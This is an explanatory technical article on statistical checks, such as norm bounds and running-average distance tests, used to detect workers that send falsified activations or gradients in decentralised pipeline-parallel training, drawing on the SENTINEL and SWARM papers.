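# Statistical checks on activations and gradients passed between pipeline stages

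## What passes between pipeline stages and what a receiver can know

Pipeline parallelism trains a neural network on several computers, each holding a different group of consecutive layers. It is used because large models do not fit in a single processor's memory. Each computer sends the outputs of its layers, called activations, to the next, until the last computer produces a prediction. Gradients are then passed back through the computers, and each computer uses them to work out how to adjust its own layers. In a data centre, where one owner controls every machine, an incorrect value sent between computers is usually the result of a fault. In decentralised training, volunteers or paid strangers contribute machines over the internet, and some may send incorrect values deliberately.

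Statistical checks are tests that the receiver runs on incoming activations or gradients without repeating the calculation that produced them. A check may compare the size of the numbers with a limit, their distribution with an expected one, or one set of numbers with another to which it must be related in a known way. These checks take little computation, but their usefulness depends on whether a wrong result can look normal enough to pass and how much harm it can then do.

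### One batch, forward and back

A stage is a group of consecutive layers, and a worker is the computer that runs it. In a simplified example, a model has three stages, and each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 3, 0.5 and 4, in that order. The input is 2 and the right answer is 10.

Stage 1 multiplies 2 by 3 and sends 6 to stage 2. Stage 2 halves it and sends 3 to stage 3, which multiplies it by 4 and predicts 12. The numbers 6 and 3 are activations, the outputs that one stage sends to the next, and are written h. The loss measures the error. Here the correct answer is 10, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and that answer, ½(12 − 10)² = 2.

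In the backward pass, stage 3 computes how fast the loss changes when its input changes, which is (12 − 10) × 4 = 8, and sends the 8 back to stage 2. Stage 2 multiplies it by its own weight and sends 4 back to stage 1. The numbers 8 and 4 are activation gradients, written g, which are derivatives of the loss with respect to an activation. Each stage also computes a parameter gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to its own weight. For stage 1 that is 4 × 2 = 8, and for stage 3 it is 2 × 3 = 6. Every weight then moves a small step against its parameter gradient, and the next batch enters.

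In a real model, a message (any h or g that one stage sends to another) is a large array, with one entry for every combination of text in the batch, token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and unit of the layer's width. In *SENTINEL*, a paper from the company Pluralis Research that proposes a checking system of the same name, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained their main model with 12 texts per worker, 1,024 tokens per text and a width of 1,024. Each message therefore holds 12 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 12,582,912 numbers, or about 25 megabytes at two bytes each. Their pipeline has 16 stages with eight workers at each. If every worker's batch travels in one piece, 240 messages cross the 15 boundaries in each training step, counting both directions. Together they contain about three billion numbers, while the model has 574 million parameters.

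That is a lot of data to inspect, but inspecting it takes far less work than producing it. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* that message size grows in proportion to model width, while the computation in the feed-forward layers grows with the square of the width. They concluded that slow internet connections are enough for training large models. For the same reason, checks that only read the messages take a smaller share of the computation as models get wider. At a width of 1,024, a square weight matrix takes 1,024 multiplications for every number it outputs, and each transformer layer has several matrices.

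### Replicas and SWARM routing

Several workers may hold the same stage. These replicas process different data, and after each step they average their parameter gradients to keep their weights identical. In the simplest arrangement, the replicas form a fixed grid, so worker 5 of stage 3 always sends to worker 5 of stage 4.

Ryabinin and colleagues built SWARM, which replaces the fixed grid with routing on the fly, for cheap cloud machines that may go offline at any moment. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on 400 of them. Processes called trainers, which need no graphics processor, route each small batch through the stages. A trainer looks up the workers serving a stage in a distributed hash table, a directory stored jointly by the participants, and picks one according to speed. A worker that needs half the time gets twice as many batches. If the chosen worker does not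 answer, the trainer temporarily bans it and sends the batch to another worker in the same stage. In the version that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe, workers never contact each other directly during the forward and backward passes. A worker returns its h to the trainer, which forwards it to a worker in the next stage, and later the trainer carries g back through the stages in reverse order.

### The threat

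SWARM copes with machines that stop responding, but a machine that responds promptly with the wrong numbers poses a different problem. The worker can send any array of the right shape in place of the correct h or g. It may do this as sabotage or to avoid work, since an array of zeros takes no computation and the worker may still collect a reward for taking part.

The three-stage example shows how far one false message reaches. Suppose that stage 2 flips the sign of one message and otherwise computes correctly:

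| | Correct run | Stage 2 sends h = −3 | Stage 2 sends g = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 242 | 2 |
| Parameter gradient of stage 3 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Parameter gradient of stage 1 | 8 | −88 | −8 |

Stages 1 and 3 computed correctly in every column. The false activation corrupts the prediction and, through it, the gradients of every stage, while the false activation gradient reaches only the stages before the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues give this difference as one reason many attacks do more damage through activations than through gradients. They also note that an error can grow as it passes through later layers and become noticeable only several stages later, in the output of an honest worker.

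Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested both kinds of falsification on language models split across six machines. In the forward attack a stage flips the sign of its activation, and in the backward attack it sends random noise instead of the gradient. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With forward attacks in 70 per cent of training iterations, the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the WikiText dataset rose from 40 to 2,504. With attacks in 30 per cent of iterations it rose only to 56, and on a dataset of arXiv abstracts the attacked model had a lower perplexity than the untouched one, 28.9 against 35.3. They suspect that the untouched model overfitted. If so, these runs are good evidence of severe damage but can't be used to measure slight damage.

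The assumptions in *SENTINEL*'s threat model limit what its experiments show. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the workers at any stage are malicious and that nobody tampers with the averaging of parameter gradients. It also assumes that honest workers run the first and last layers (in the experiments, the first and the final two), because anyone who controls the input text or the loss could corrupt training without altering the messages between stages. It initially assumes that attackers do not cooperate, and later relaxes this in part.

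### Why robust averaging does not carry over

Researchers have long studied malicious participants in data-parallel training, where every worker holds the whole model and submits a parameter gradient. All the submissions estimate the same quantity, so the coordinator can replace the average with a robust rule such as Krum, which keeps the submission closest to its neighbours, so that a few absurd values do no harm. Discarding one submission loses a little data.

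By contrast, a stage waiting for an activation has to process a particular batch, and only one worker has computed the activation of that batch. The other replicas have sent activations of other texts, and averaging the activation of a recipe with that of a court judgment doesn't produce the activation of any text. Lu and colleagues call this a "lack of comparable values" and add that activations vary more with the data than gradients do.

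Robust averaging, applied when the replicas of the next stage combine their parameter gradients, may not remove the damage, because even with an honest majority at every stage, most batches can pass through at least one malicious worker. The harsher of the two standard mixtures in *SENTINEL* has three malicious workers out of eight at each of the 13 stages open to attack. If all of them attacked at once, a batch on a random route would meet only honest workers with a probability of (5/8)¹³, about 1 in 450, so almost every parameter gradient in the average would rest on falsified data. This is the extreme case, since only some attackers are active at a time in the experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran Krum and a related rule, Bulyan, together with their own checks and saw no significant effect on convergence. That test shows that the two defences can be used together, but not what robust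 averaging would achieve alone.

### Recomputation and its price

Recomputation is an exact way to check a message. It runs the sender's calculation again with the sender's input and weights, then compares the result with the message. A check works without redundant computation if it never does this and judges the message only by its contents and other information the receiver already has.

Lu and colleagues built the exact kind of check. Each stage keeps a copy of the layers of the stage before it. In the three-stage example, stage 2 sends stage 3 both its input and its output, the pair (6, 3). Stage 3 runs its copy of stage 2 on the 6, gets 3, and accepts. An attacker at stage 2 could still pass this check by sending (−6, −3), which is also a matching pair. To prevent this, stage 1 also sends its 6 directly to stage 3, over a "jumping connection", and stage 3 checks that the two inputs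 agree. The backward pass works the same way in reverse.

The paper claims 100 per cent detection, but this is a logical deduction, and the experiments do not test the detector separately. The claim also assumes that the attacker controls one stage at a time. Two neighbouring stages working together could defeat the scheme. The first would send the same false output array down both connections, and the second, which should have caught this, would raise no alarm and compute correctly from there on.

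Every stage in the middle of the pipeline does roughly twice the work. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) also mention the additional GPU memory in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, the earlier version of the paper. They had to turn off dropout, which randomly silences units during training, so that the original and the copy would give the same result.

Dolatabadi and colleagues credit the duplicate-work approach with perfect detection at half the speed, processing 6,483 tokens per second against SENTINEL's 12,966. They call the comparison conceptual, and the smaller figure is exactly half the larger. In their setup, 160 of 320 workers repeat the work of the other 160, whereas in the design of Lu and colleagues the copy sits in the next stage. Half speed is a reasonable estimate for either arrangement, but it was not measured. Recomputing only a random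 sample of messages would take less compute, but Dolatabadi and colleagues reject that option because some attacks ruin training within a few iterations, before a sample is certain to catch them.

### What the receiver has instead

A receiver that does not recompute can draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is past messages from the same stage. They belong to other texts, but the weights change only slightly from step to step, so the typical size and spread of the numbers should change slowly too. The second, if available, is messages from other replicas at the same step. These also belong to other texts, but they come from identical weights, so there is no drift to account for. The third is the set of mathematical relations that any correct message must satisfy. By definition, g is the rate at which the loss changes with small changes in h. In the example, g is 4 for the first activation,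 so raising that activation from 6 to 6.01 should raise the loss by about 0.04.

Only recomputation singles out the correct message, up to rounding error. Every other check accepts a set of arrays, called its acceptance region, that includes the correct message. SENTINEL's expected value is a running mean over past messages and those of other replicas.

How much of this evidence is available depends on who is checking. An ordinary peer sees only what reaches it. In a fixed grid with eight replicas, that is one of eight message streams, and in SWARM it is a changing sample from many senders. With a single pipeline, which Lu and colleagues say is all most organisers can afford, there are no other replicas. A peer's verdict is also weak evidence for anyone else, since a malicious peer can report an error whatever it receives.

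SENTINEL therefore puts verifier nodes between the stages. A verifier node is a machine that everyone trusts, and in the fixed grid it receives the messages of all replicas. It needs no graphics processor, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate its cost at $0.154 an hour, against $1.212 for a worker. In SWARM, they have the trainers do the checking. They assume that the organiser of the network runs the trainers, whereas in the original design the peers run them. Each of the 32 trainers keeps its own running means, based only on the batches it has handled. The trainers synchronise these means once, at the end of an initial phase with only honest workers, and after that they share only their records of violations and bans.

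### Counting detections

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well such a checker identifies malicious workers. Precision is the share of flagged workers that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

*SENTINEL*, for example, reports a precision of 91.9 per cent and a recall of 87.2 per cent for a run on the OpenWebText dataset with mixed attacks, in which 39 workers were malicious (three at each of 13 stages). These percentages are consistent with the checks flagging 37 workers, of which 34 were malicious and three honest, and missing five malicious workers. Precision is then 34/37, recall is 34/39, and F1 is 2 × 34/(37 + 39), or 89.5 per cent.

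These figures weight every worker equally. Missing an attacker that adds faint noise lowers recall as much as missing one that wrecks the model, and catching an attacker after a thousand steps scores as well as catching one after five. Because a high F1 means little on its own, the paper also reports the number of steps before a ban and the model's final loss.

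## Bounds on the size of activations and gradients

The simplest check on a message limits how large its numbers may be. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the root mean square (RMS), roughly the size of a typical entry. For example, the array (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and an RMS of about 3.5. In a norm check, the receiver computes one of these measures for the whole message or for each token, and accepts the message only if the result is between a lower and an upper bound. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per number.

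### Why each stage needs its own bounds

A transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The running sum, called the residual stream, is what one stage sends to the next, and its norm tends to grow with every layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is L, so the norm is about √L. This is about 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. An upper bound of 3 would therefore work for messages sent after four layers but reject honest messages sent after sixteen.

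The actual growth of activations with depth depends on where the model applies normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three placements. Normalising the sum after each layer keeps its variance (the squared RMS, if the entries average zero) roughly constant with depth. If the model normalises only the input of each layer, as Llama 3 does, the variance grows linearly with depth before training and exponentially as training proceeds. Normalising both the input and the output of each layer keeps the growth roughly linear.

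The bounds also depend on other design choices, so an organiser can't copy them from another architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes a model that learns how strongly each layer writes to the residual stream. At 1.3 billion parameters, its final variance is 4 times that of the ordinary model with normalised inputs, and the ratio is 94 when both inputs and outputs are normalised. The corresponding norms are about 2 and 10 times as large.

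The receiver also has to refit the bounds to recent honest values during training, because the size of activations changes. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued a training run from near the point where its activations were largest. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent at a falling one.

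### Rejecting and clipping

When a receiver rejects a message that falls outside the bounds, the pipeline still needs values to pass on. In SENTINEL, as Dolatabadi and colleagues describe it, the verifier node passes a suspicious activation to the next stage, then replaces that batch's gradients with a running mean of past gradients in the backward pass. This mean may be very small. If the gradients of different batches were independent and equally large, a running mean over eight replicas with SENTINEL's decay rate of 0.8 would have about 12 per cent of the norm of a single gradient, so rejecting an honest message would waste most of the batch.

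With clipping, the receiver keeps a message whose norm exceeds the upper bound but scales it down to the bound. If the norm is twice the bound, the receiver halves every entry, which leaves the direction unchanged. Clipping changes an honest message only slightly if its norm is just above the bound. It cannot repair an array of zeros or a message that points in the wrong direction.

The size of a gradient matters directly, because the parameter gradients a stage computes are proportional to the g it receives. Suppose seven honest replicas each contribute a parameter gradient of 1 and an attacker contributes −100. The average is −11.6, and the weight moves the wrong way. If the receiver had clipped the attacker's message so that it contributed only −2, the average would be 0.6, which is too small but has the right sign.

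The clipping has to happen before the replicas average their gradients. Most training runs also clip the averaged parameter gradient, but this shrinks honest and false contributions alike. Dolatabadi and colleagues list a clipping norm of 1.0 for their main model, but with the checks off, attackers who sent gradients of all ones still raised its final loss from 3.8 to 10.6.

The size of an activation has a less direct effect. McClendon and colleagues point out that if each layer normalises its input, the next layer's computation depends far more on the direction of a token's vector than on its scale. Scale still matters because later layers add their outputs to that vector. If a stage sends the vector at 100 times its proper size, those layers add outputs of the usual size, which barely change it.

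### What a norm check excludes

A lower bound excludes arrays of zeros. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments with the checks off, replacing activations with zeros did more damage than any other activation attack. The final loss was 11.76, the same as guessing uniformly among the about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

An upper bound excludes large rescalings and values that cause overflow. In the 16-bit format FP16, results above the maximum of 65,504 become infinite, and further arithmetic can turn them into NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with a bound always gives false, so a program that rejects messages whose norm exceeds the bound will accept a message whose norm is NaN. The program should accept a message only if its norm lies within the bounds. It must also compute the norm in a wider format, because the square of a harmless activation of 300 already exceeds the FP16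 limit.

### A narrow range that includes every direction

Honest norms can vary very little. If a token's vector has 1,024 entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared norm has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. The norm is then about 32, with a standard deviation of 45/(2 × 32), or about 0.7. Bounds of 30 and 34 would accept more than 99 per cent of honest tokens.

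These bounds restrict only a vector's length, so the accepted vectors form a thin spherical shell that includes every direction. A vector drawn at random from this shell is almost at right angles to the correct message, so it lies about 45 (32 × √2) away from it. The receiver accepts this vector but rejects the zero vector, which is only 32 away.

In the single-author preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) reports that activation norms concentrate in a thin shell in eighteen language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. He argues that models must therefore encode most of the variation between inputs in the direction of their activations. If he is right, a norm check measures one of the least informative properties of a message.

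Dolatabadi and colleagues tested several attacks that leave the norm unchanged or nearly so. In runs without checks, the final loss was 3.82 with no attackers, 4.11 when attackers reversed the sign of every entry in their activations, and 4.67 when they reversed a random 1 per cent of the signs. Reversing signs does not change the norm. The loss rose to 7.68 when attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier in place of the current ones. These were genuine activations of other texts, so their norm should also have been about right.

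### Massive activations

The check is even weaker on real activations because of how they differ from the normal distribution. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the two largest entries were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so the activations passed at almost every stage boundary in such a model would include them.

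If a token has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the other 4,095 equal to 1, its norm is √(1,000,000 + 4,095), or about 1,002. An attacker who doubles all 4,095 small coordinates raises the norm to √(1,000,000 + 16,380), or about 1,008, an increase of only 0.6 per cent.

Normal variation can easily hide such a change. Across 100 texts, Sun and colleagues measured a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B. A change of one standard deviation in that coordinate changes the token's norm by about 120. An attacker who left the two massive coordinates unchanged would have to raise the RMS of all the others to about 13 to change the norm as much. A bound on the norm that allows for normal variation therefore leaves the ordinary coordinates almost unchecked at tokens with massive activations.

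Massive activations are absent at the start of training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that their ratio to the median often peaks early and then declines, and that the curve differs between shallow, middle and deep layers. They also become more isolated during training. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three leading coordinates had settled by about step 4,000, but the gap between the leading group and the rest was still widening at step 143,000. Most of the SENTINEL runs lasted 5,000 steps. Step counts are not directly comparable between models with different batch sizes, but longer runs of larger models probably give an attacker more room to hide changes behind the massive coordinates.

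### Finer checks and their costs

**Norms per token** keep the few tokens with massive activations from hiding changes in the others. They also expose damage that barely changes the norm of the whole message. In SENTINEL's main model, a message has 12,288 tokens. If their entries followed the normal distribution above, the norm of the whole message would be about 3,547, with the same standard deviation of 0.7. Zeroing one token would lower that norm by only 0.14 but would lower the token's own norm from 32 to 0.

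This check has a higher risk of false alarms. If one honest token in 10,000 falls outside its bounds, an honest message contains 1.2 such tokens on average. The bounds must also allow for honest tokens with unusually small or large norms, a variation that *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes.

Tokens with massive activations need a separate range, and the receiver may not know which tokens belong in it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that the value of a single coordinate at the input to one feed-forward network determines whether a token develops them. A receiver further along the pipeline doesn't see that input, so an attacker could give an ordinary token a false massive activation that puts its norm in the separate range. This could do real harm, because Sun and colleagues found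 that later layers direct most of their attention to tokens with massive activations.

**Bounds per coordinate** would expose the doubling in the example, and they can be tight for massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of its mean. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the vector of a token with massive activations keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and a stable norm through the middle layers.

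The organiser has to learn these bounds in each run, because which coordinates are massive depends on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues found no overlap among the top three coordinates in three runs of Pythia-410m. In their own 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207 before settling at about step 5,000. A receiver that fixes its list of coordinates too early will monitor the wrong ones.

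Ordinary coordinates also need wide bounds, because a message has 12.6 million entries. Even with limits at five standard deviations, an honest message with normally distributed entries would contain about seven violations. Within these limits, an attacker can reverse every sign or add one standard deviation to nearly every entry. Adding one standard deviation would raise the norm from 32 to about 45, so a norm check would catch it. Reversing the signs would pass both checks if the honest values were symmetric around zero.

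**Norms that exclude outliers** leave out the massive coordinates. In the example with 4,095 small entries, the remaining norm is 64, and doubling the small entries raises it to 128. But the excluded coordinates are then open to attack. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. If the receiver drops the largest entry of each token, the attacker can set the entry of 1,000 to zero. The receiver then drops one of the ones and gets a norm of 63.98 instead of 63.99, a difference too small to reveal the change.

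The receiver can close this gap by storing the positions of the massive coordinates and giving those coordinates separate, tight bounds. It could also overwrite them with their usual values. When Sun and colleagues set these coordinates to their means, perplexity stayed at 5.47. They tested this on a trained model and at one layer, so the result doesn't show that overwriting is harmless throughout training.

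### Separate bounds for gradients

Dolatabadi and colleagues describe activations as orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients. Part of the reason may be that the loss is averaged over tokens. If the average covers the 12,288 tokens in a message, each token's gradient carries a factor of 1/12,288. A range suited to activations would reject every honest gradient, so gradients need their own bounds, which have to change whenever the number of tokens averaged changes.

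The size of a gradient also depends on how wrong the model's prediction is. In the three-stage example, the prediction was 12, the right answer was 10, and stage 3 sent back a gradient of 8. If the right answer had been 11.9, the activations would have been the same but the gradient would have been 0.4. Text that the model predicts well can therefore produce much smaller gradients than text it predicts badly, even if the activations are equally large. This is a reason to expect gradient norms to vary more between batches than activation norms, though it doesn't show how much more.

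McClendon and colleagues found that the gradient at the token with the largest activations is roughly inversely proportional to that token's RMS. If the activation bounds change, the gradient bounds may therefore have to move in the opposite direction.

For gradients, the upper bound matters more than the lower one. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' runs without checks, the final loss was 3.94 when attackers sent zeros as gradients, compared with 11.76 when they sent zeros as activations. A zero gradient keeps the earlier stages from learning from one batch, but a gradient that is far too large can outweigh those of all the other replicas.

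*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a similar limit on size, applied to data-parallel updates rather than to messages between pipeline stages. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained over the internet by participants who didn't need approval to join. They submitted pseudo-gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's weights, and the system scaled each submission relative to the median norm so that no participant could dominate the average. A validator also scored a sample of participants on small amounts of data. A SENTINEL verifier node could also compute a median norm across the replicas of a stage, and one very large gradient would stand out against it.

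## Tests that compare a message with an expected distribution

A norm check reduces a message or token to a single number. A receiver can use much more of the message by comparing it with what the sending stage normally produces. Such a test needs an expected value or distribution, a measure of distance from it, and a rule for flagging messages whose distance is abnormal.

An honest message is usually some distance from the reference point, because it comes from particular texts. The receiver therefore compares this distance with those of past honest messages. A much smaller distance than usual is as suspicious as a much larger one, because no real text produces the average activation.

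### Averages and stored samples

A test can use the average of the replicas' messages at the current step as its reference point, but this average is noisy and easy to contaminate. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, its average over eight replicas still has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and each attacker's message makes up an eighth of that average. In a pipeline without replicas, the average is the message itself, so the distance between them is always zero.

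A running average over past steps is smoother and also works with a single replica, though it lags behind the changing weights.

Both averages keep only the mean. If a coordinate is always either −1 or 1, its average may be 0, a value that no honest message contains. A stored sample of past messages would show that the coordinate takes only those two values. It also preserves the spread of each coordinate and the correlations between coordinates. But it takes more memory and computation, and the receiver has to keep replacing old messages as the weights change.

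### SENTINEL's running average

SENTINEL's running mean is an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent values more weight. At step t, the verifier node computes

m_t = β × m_{t−1} + (1 − β) × (average of the replicas' messages at step t)

The decay rate β is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to older values. Dolatabadi and colleagues set it to 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients after trial runs without attackers. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, they used 0.99 and 0.85.

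Suppose the EMA of one coordinate is 2.0, and the average across replicas is 3.0 at the next step and 2.5 at the step after that. With a decay rate of 0.9, the EMA moves to 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1 and then to 2.14. With a decay rate of 0.8, it moves to 2.2 and then to 2.26. A message loses half its weight after about seven steps at 0.9 and about three at 0.8.

The verifier compares the messages from step t with m_{t−1}, so no message influences its own reference point. It also leaves flagged messages out of the next update.

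The verifier averages messages entry by entry, so the EMA has the same shape as a message. The EMA combines the fifth token of one text with the fifth tokens of many others, which are usually different words, so most of the variation between texts cancels out. If messages are independent, a decay rate of 0.9 and eight replicas leave about 8 per cent of the original standard deviation. The EMA contains almost no information about the text in the current batch, so a genuine activation computed from another text with the current weights would be at a normal distance from it.

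In SWARM, each trainer updates its own EMA with one message at a time instead of an average of eight. By the same calculation, this leaves 23 per cent of the variation in activations and 33 per cent in gradients. Trainers could therefore judge the same worker differently. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that the gradient EMAs of their 32 trainers differ only on a scale of 10⁻⁷, but gradients are very small, so this difference is hard to interpret without knowing their typical size. Their plot of the distances that the trainers computed for one worker at layer 12 is more convincing, because the distances follow similar paths.

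### Four distances

SENTINEL measures four distances between a message and the EMA and flags the message if any falls outside its normal range. The table shows three of these distances for an EMA of (3, 1, −1, −3).

| Message | Mean absolute difference | Squared distance after standardising | Share of flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (3, 1, 1, −5) | 1 | 0.21 | 25% |
| Honest, doubled: (6, 2, 2, −10) | 3.5 | 0.21 | 25% |
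| Honest, signs reversed: (−3, −1, −1, 5) | 4 | 3.79 | 75% |
| All zeros | 2 | undefined | 100% |
| Copy of the EMA: (3, 1, −1, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

**The mean absolute difference** is the average gap between corresponding entries. For the honest message, the gaps are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the average is 1. This distance responds to changes in size and to large shifts in any direction. Because it does not square the gaps, a few massive activations do not dominate the result. In the earlier example, doubling a token's 4,095 entries of 1 raised its norm by only 0.6 per cent. If the EMA equals the original token, the same change produces a mean absolute difference of almost 1, about the size of the original small entries.

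**The squared distance after standardising** compares patterns regardless of size. The verifier subtracts each array's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The EMA in the example becomes (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) and the honest message becomes (1, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67). The average squared gap between them is 0.21. This quantity equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two arrays, so it is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for uncorrelated arrays and 4 for exact opposites.

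Multiplying the message by any positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. A constant array has a standard deviation of zero, so the program must handle it separately to avoid dividing by zero. Massive activations also dominate this distance. If the first token of each of the 12 texts in a message has one entry of 1,000, and the other 12.6 million entries have magnitudes of about 1, those 12 entries account for nearly half of the sum of squares.

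**The share of flipped signs** is the fraction of entries whose sign differs from that of the EMA. It ignores size. Zero has no sign, so in common numerical software every entry of an array of zeros counts as flipped. The measure works well for coordinates whose mean is far from zero relative to their spread. For a normally distributed coordinate with a mean one standard deviation above zero, about 16 per cent of honest values have the opposite sign, and reversing all signs raises this to 84 per cent. If the mean is zero, the share is 50 per cent with or without the reversal. Gradients probably average close to zero at most coordinates, which may be why reversed gradients went undetected in the main experiments.

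**The sliced Wasserstein distance** compares whole distributions of values. The Wasserstein distance between two equally long lists of numbers is the average gap between numbers of the same rank after both lists are sorted. It measures how far the values of one list would have to move to become the other. Vectors with 1,024 coordinates can't be sorted this way, so the sliced version projects each token's vector onto a random direction, which gives one number per token. It does the same for the EMA, sorts both lists and averages the gaps. The final distance is the mean over many random directions.

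Sorting discards which token had which value. Suppose the four numbers in the table were the projections of four tokens. The sorted EMA is (−3, −1, 1, 3) and the sorted honest message is (−5, 1, 1, 3), so the distance is 1. After a sign reversal, the sorted message is (−3, −1, −1, 5), and the distance is again 1. An attacker could also swap the vectors of different tokens without changing the distance. The distance does change when values become too spread out, too concentrated or unusually distributed. In one example that Dolatabadi and colleagues plot, it rose beyond its bounds as soon as two workers began to reverse a random 1 per cent of the signs in their activations.

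The EMA is an odd reference point for this distance. Averaging removes most of the variation between texts, so the EMA's tokens are much closer together than those of any real message, and even an honest message is some way from it. If the reference were instead a stored sample of real token vectors, an honest message would be close to it, and a change in the distribution might be easier to detect.

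### What the checks cost

Each stage of the main model has about 19 million weights, excluding the input and output embeddings. Its forward pass takes roughly 38,000 arithmetic operations for every number in the message. The EMA update and the three entry-by-entry distances need perhaps 20 operations per number in total. Each random projection adds about two, and sorting adds very little. Even with 100 projections, the checks would need less than 1 per cent of the forward pass's arithmetic.

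This is an estimate of work rather than time. A verifier node without a graphics processor may spend longer moving the arrays through memory than doing the arithmetic. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, but they give neither the number of projections nor any timings. They report the training speed with the checks on but not with them off.

### Does the memory help?

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested whether the EMA is necessary by setting both decay rates to zero and letting attackers send activations from 100 steps earlier.

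| Decay rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 100% | 37.5 | 6.248 |
| 0.6 | 94.7% | 100% | 97.3 | 3.894 |
| 0.9 for activations, 0.8 for gradients | 100% | 100% | 100 | 3.826 |
| 0.99 | 90.0% | 100% | 94.7 | 3.875 |

Without memory, the checks caught every attacker but also flagged most of the honest workers. The precision of 23.08 per cent matches 24/104, which would fit the checks flagging all eight workers at each of the 13 stages open to attack. The high loss may therefore come largely from rejecting honest work.

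Contamination could explain this collapse. With a decay rate of zero, a single undetected false message makes up an eighth of the next reference point, and honest messages then look abnormal. With a decay rate of 0.9, it makes up only an eightieth.

The verifier compares each message with the EMA of the previous step, so in the zero setting the reference point is the previous step's average, although the paper describes it as the instantaneous average. The experiment shows that one earlier step is too little to compare against. It does not test a comparison between replicas at the same step, such as measuring each message against the median of the other seven.

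Another problem is that the figures in the row for the standard settings are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for delayed gradients, whereas its main results for delayed activations give a precision of 88.9 per cent and a loss of 3.841. With either set of figures, the standard settings do far better than a decay rate of zero, but they may be no better at identifying attackers than rates of 0.6 or 0.99.

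Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the choice of decay rate matters little, which is fair for detection but less clearly so for the loss. When they repeated the main experiment on delayed activations with five random seeds, the loss averaged 3.843 with a standard deviation of 0.008. If the setups are comparable, losses of 3.894 and 3.875 are outside that variation.

The perfect recall at an EMA decay of 0.99 is surprising because the EMA's contents are then 100 steps old on average, the same age as the false activations. The checks must have responded to something other than the attacker's lag behind the reference point, and the paper doesn't explain what.

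### One distance at a time

In another experiment, the verifiers used a single distance measure to detect a mix of activation and gradient attacks. The worker counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Distance | Attackers caught | Honest workers flagged | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped signs | 30 of 36 | 40 | 56.6 | 8.882 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 34 of 36 | 51 | 56.2 | 6.332 |
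| Squared, after standardising | 27 of 36 | 9 | 75.0 | 10.274 |
| Mean absolute difference | 32 of 36 | 13 | 79.0 | 3.883 |
| All four | 36 of 39 | 7 | 87.8 | 3.831 |

Using the mean absolute difference alone kept the loss within about 0.05 of the result with all four distances. The standardised distance had almost as high an F1, but the model ended up close to useless. This distance probably missed at least one attacker whose gradients were far too large, since standardising removes size, but the paper does not list which attackers each distance missed.

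The combination of four distances flagged fewer honest workers than any single distance. This is unexpected, because flagging a message when any of the four is abnormal should raise more false alarms than checking only one with the same bounds. One possible explanation is that attackers who stay in the run corrupt the EMA and the inputs of later stages, which makes honest workers look suspicious. Catching more attackers early would then reduce false alarms.

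The counts imply 36 attackers in the runs with one distance and 39 in the run with all four, so the runs being compared were not identical. Dolatabadi and colleagues also did not remove one distance at a time from the full set. The results support using several distances, but they don't show that all four are necessary.

### Compressed messages

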